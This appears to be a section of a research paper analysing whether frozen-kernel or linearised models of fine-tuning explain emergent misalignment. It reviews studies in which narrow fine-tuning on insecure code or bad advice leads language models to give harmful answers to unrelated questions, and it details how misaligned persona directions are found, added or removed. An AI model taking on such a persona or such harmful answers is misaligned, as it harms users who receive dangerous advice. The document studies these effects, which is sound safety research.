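Suppose a model can either misbehave or not, and the logit for misbehaving, relative to the alternative, rises steadily from −6 to 6 over 100 steps. The probability of misbehaviour is about 10% at step 32 and 90% at step 68, so most of the change happens within about 37 steps. If misbehaving instead requires ten tokens in a row, and each token's probability follows this path, the probability of the full answer stays below 10% until step 61 and then reaches 90% in about 27 steps. If the model always picks its most likely token, the behaviour changes in a single step.

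None of this requires the features to change. Plotting logits instead of the rate of bad answers would show whether anything abrupt happened inside the model.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of such behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

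Misalignment rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They also found, across eight open models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

The last-layer model rules out emergent misalignment in many of these experiments, because it assumes that only the output layer changes, and that layer was frozen. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained LoRA adapters only on the attention and feed-forward layers of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27 to 35% of the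 time.

The linearised model is harder to rule out. It can account for the security-course result because its kernel depends on the whole context, including the request. A model that has been asked for flawed code also assigns that code a higher probability, so each training token changes the model less. Measurements are needed to determine whether these effects are large enough to explain the result.

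### Why misalignment can arrive late

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned on both random seeds. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. On average, the models in those runs had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint where their alignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code models.

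This apparently separate phase of learning would look similar under a frozen kernel with unequal eigenvalues. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues on the training data are 1 and 0.05, 95% of the starting squared loss lies along the first eigenvector, and the answer to an unrelated question depends only on the second.

| Time | Training loss removed | Unrelated change completed | Angle between current and first update |
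|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 5% | 5° |
| 3 | 96% | 14% | 39° |
| 5 | 97% | 22% | 77° |
| 40 | 99.9% | 86% | 87° |

Real kernels can have a much wider spread of eigenvalues than this, as section 5 showed for RoBERTa. Late onset is therefore compatible with the linearised model. A change can also begin well before it becomes statistically significant, so the true delay may be shorter than the measured one. Schreiber and Goldstein do not report the kernel or feature measurements that would distinguish between these explanations.

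Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared successive checkpoints of very low-rank adapters and reported a sudden change of direction during training. Such a change is also compatible with a frozen kernel. In the example, the kernel is constant, yet the update turns by 72 degrees between times 1 and 5, a short part of the run (last column). A turn like this happens whenever training finishes a quickly learned part of the task and a slower part remains.

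It is also disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did not find the same signature, though Nadaf notes that it used one dataset and did not report repeated seeds or a null model.

Gradient lengths could provide a sharper test, because the linearised model does not allow them to grow while the training data stay the same. The same paper measured them while training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They spiked at each switch, but the linearised model allows those spikes because new data bring new errors. A steady rise on unchanged data would be stronger evidence against the model, provided it exceeded the noise from small batches and also appeared under plain gradient descent.

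### Different datasets, one direction

Fine-tuning a model on different kinds of bad advice tends to change it in the same way. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the average activation change in several models fine-tuned this way and found cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction taken from one model cut misalignment in two others by 90% and 78%. Nadaf also compared three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, after subtracting a common component, found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matched size.

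The linearised model, with its frozen kernel, can produce this convergence. By the formula in section 7, the products $J_xJ_{x_u}^{\top}$ of embedding derivatives help determine how training on one prompt moves the embedding of another. Every run started from the same checkpoint, so these products were initially the same function of the inputs in every run. If a few directions dominate them, training on different datasets will move the embeddings in similar directions. However, nobody has computed these products and used them to predict the shared direction.

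Haseeb and Tahir found that the agreement extends to particular parts of the network. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved activations towards misalignment, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Putting the original model's output back into each fine-tune's top five heads had the following effect on the rate of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Fine-tuned | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
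|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the heads' layers do not explain the difference. But the test used only nine prompts, and all three head rankings used answers written by the medical model, which may have made them more alike. Shared heads also do not show whether the kernel changed, since a small linear update can act through a few heads.

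Nadaf's interventions give better evidence that the relevant features existed before fine-tuning. He extracted a small set of activation directions from the original model by having it read identical answers as if they came from a reckless or a careful speaker. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

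This is compatible with fine-tuning that reuses old features, but the removal may simply have prevented the model from learning from the data at all, since the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained on. When Nadaf removed the same directions only after training, 64% of the misalignment remained.

### Do the gradients overlap before training?

If the kernel is frozen, whatever connects insecure code to harmful answers must already exist at the starting weights. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for this connection by computing a compressed loss gradient for each of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They then measured each gradient's average similarity to the gradients of harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given to unrelated questions.

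The result is an AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. A value of 0.5 means the gradients do not distinguish the two groups.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.431 |
| After fine-tuning on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.865 |
| After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers | 0.247 | 0.832 |

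Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship appears only after the model has become misaligned. For Mistral, this would be a new similarity between inputs, which a frozen kernel rules out. The starting gradients also differ in the wrong direction, with an AUC of 0.431, meaning the secure code was closer to the harmful answers than the insecure code was. With 6,000 examples in each group, random variation among the code examples would normally move the AUC by only about 0.005.

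But the test measures more than the kernel, because loss gradients also contain the prediction errors, as with the Fisher matrix in section 10. After training on insecure code, the model assigns more probability to insecure code and less to secure code, so the AUC could change even if $K$ did not. The gradients also come only from the last four transformer blocks. The value of 0.247 is another reason for caution, because in that case the fine-tuned Qwen model linked Mistral's harmful answers much more to secure code than to insecure code.

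The Mistral result therefore counts as unpredicted. To show that the linearised model rules it out, researchers would need to compare output gradients for the same tokens before and after training, or recompute the score with the errors held fixed.

Nadaf tested a forecast from the starting weights more directly. For each unrelated prompt $i$, let $\mathcal M_i$ be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The predicted effect of the first Adam step on dataset $D$ is then

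$$R_i=-\big\langle\nabla\mathcal M_i(\theta_0),\;\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mathcal L_D(\theta_0))\big\rangle$$

up to the learning rate. This applies the sign-based update of section 4 to a whole dataset. Across 75 groups of prompts, the forecast had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that Nadaf later measured, and it remained about as good after 375 steps. The linearised model was therefore a fairly good guide to which prompts would move most.

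It predicted poorly which data would cause the harm. The forecasts for insecure code and for the same code in an educational setting correlated at 0.99 across prompt groups. Insecure code had the larger predicted effect in 69% of groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both. The cosine overlap with misalignment was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary chat, and 0.032 for the insecure data with its prompts and answers scrambled. Random directions had almost no overlap.

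The judged answers were inconclusive because the usual difference between the datasets did not appear in this model. Training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the educational version. Nadaf also found that the total weight changes of the three published misaligned models overlapped with misalignment five to seven times less than a first step on insecure code did. A frozen kernel is compatible with the ranking of prompts, but it has not predicted the difference between harmful and harmless datasets.

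### Which questions go wrong

A model misaligned by fine-tuning may answer one question harmfully and the next normally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether the model's activations before fine-tuning can predict this variation. They used LoRA fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and had other models judge 50 or 100 answers to each question.

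A sparse linear regression was fitted to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. Its inputs were the last layer's activations before fine-tuning, projected onto 150 random directions and then squared. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 22 to 52% of the variance. With shuffled scores, it explained none. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, worked about as well, at 27 to 48%.

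This favours fixed features, because under a frozen kernel the starting model and the training data must together determine which questions go wrong. But the support is limited because the activations also encode a question's topic. If questions about money go wrong more often after training on financial advice, the regression can fit that pattern whether or not the features change. Repeating the regression with sentence vectors from an unrelated model would be a useful control. The regression also used scores collected after fine-tuning, whereas a kernel calculation could predict those scores without seeing any of them.

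Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each test question's starting activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts. When the overlap was greater, the question's activation later changed in a way that better matched the changes in the training prompts. For the last token in layer 32, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation in this match, compared with 3% for random directions. In the final layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. The changes in activation contradict the last-layer model, but their dependence on starting similarity is compatible with the linearised model.

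Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a solution that fits the training data without broad misalignment. On the larger question sets, no run scored more than about four points out of 100 better than a run with a higher training loss. This result does not distinguish a frozen kernel from a changing one. A convex, linearised loss would produce it, but so would gradient flow in any network, because the schedule then changes only how fast the model moves along its path.

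### Adding updates and changing the rank

Linearised models also predict, without any kernel calculation, that if the weight changes from several fine-tunes of the same starting model are added together, the resulting logit changes also add up. Nadaf combined adapters from four fine-tunes, each on bad data from a different domain. The combined adapter raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6, but three of the four adapters each produced a larger increase on their own.

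The gains would level off even if the logits added exactly, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, so this result does not show that linearity fails. The combination can also fall below its parts if the adapters together raise competing tokens more than the target. The linearised model therefore does not predict the result, and Nadaf's comparison would properly test the model if it used logits.

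Nadaf also describes a finding by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that is harder to reconcile with the account of LoRA in section 9. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, LoRA training on insecure code moved the activations towards a misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning on the same data from the same starting weights did not. The cosine between the activation change and the persona direction shrank as the rank increased, and it had the opposite sign under full fine-tuning.

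A random projection that preserves the kernel on average should not reverse the direction of an effect. If the two runs fitted the training data equally well, the result therefore means that at least one of three assumptions is false: the kernel is frozen, the LoRA kernel is close to the full one, and training follows plain gradient descent. It does not show which one. The use of Adam could explain the result by itself, for the reason given in section 9. Repeating the comparison with SGD at matched training loss would test this.

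Direct evidence that the kernel changed is rare in all these cases, though the long RLVR run on hard problems in section 8 comes closer to providing it.
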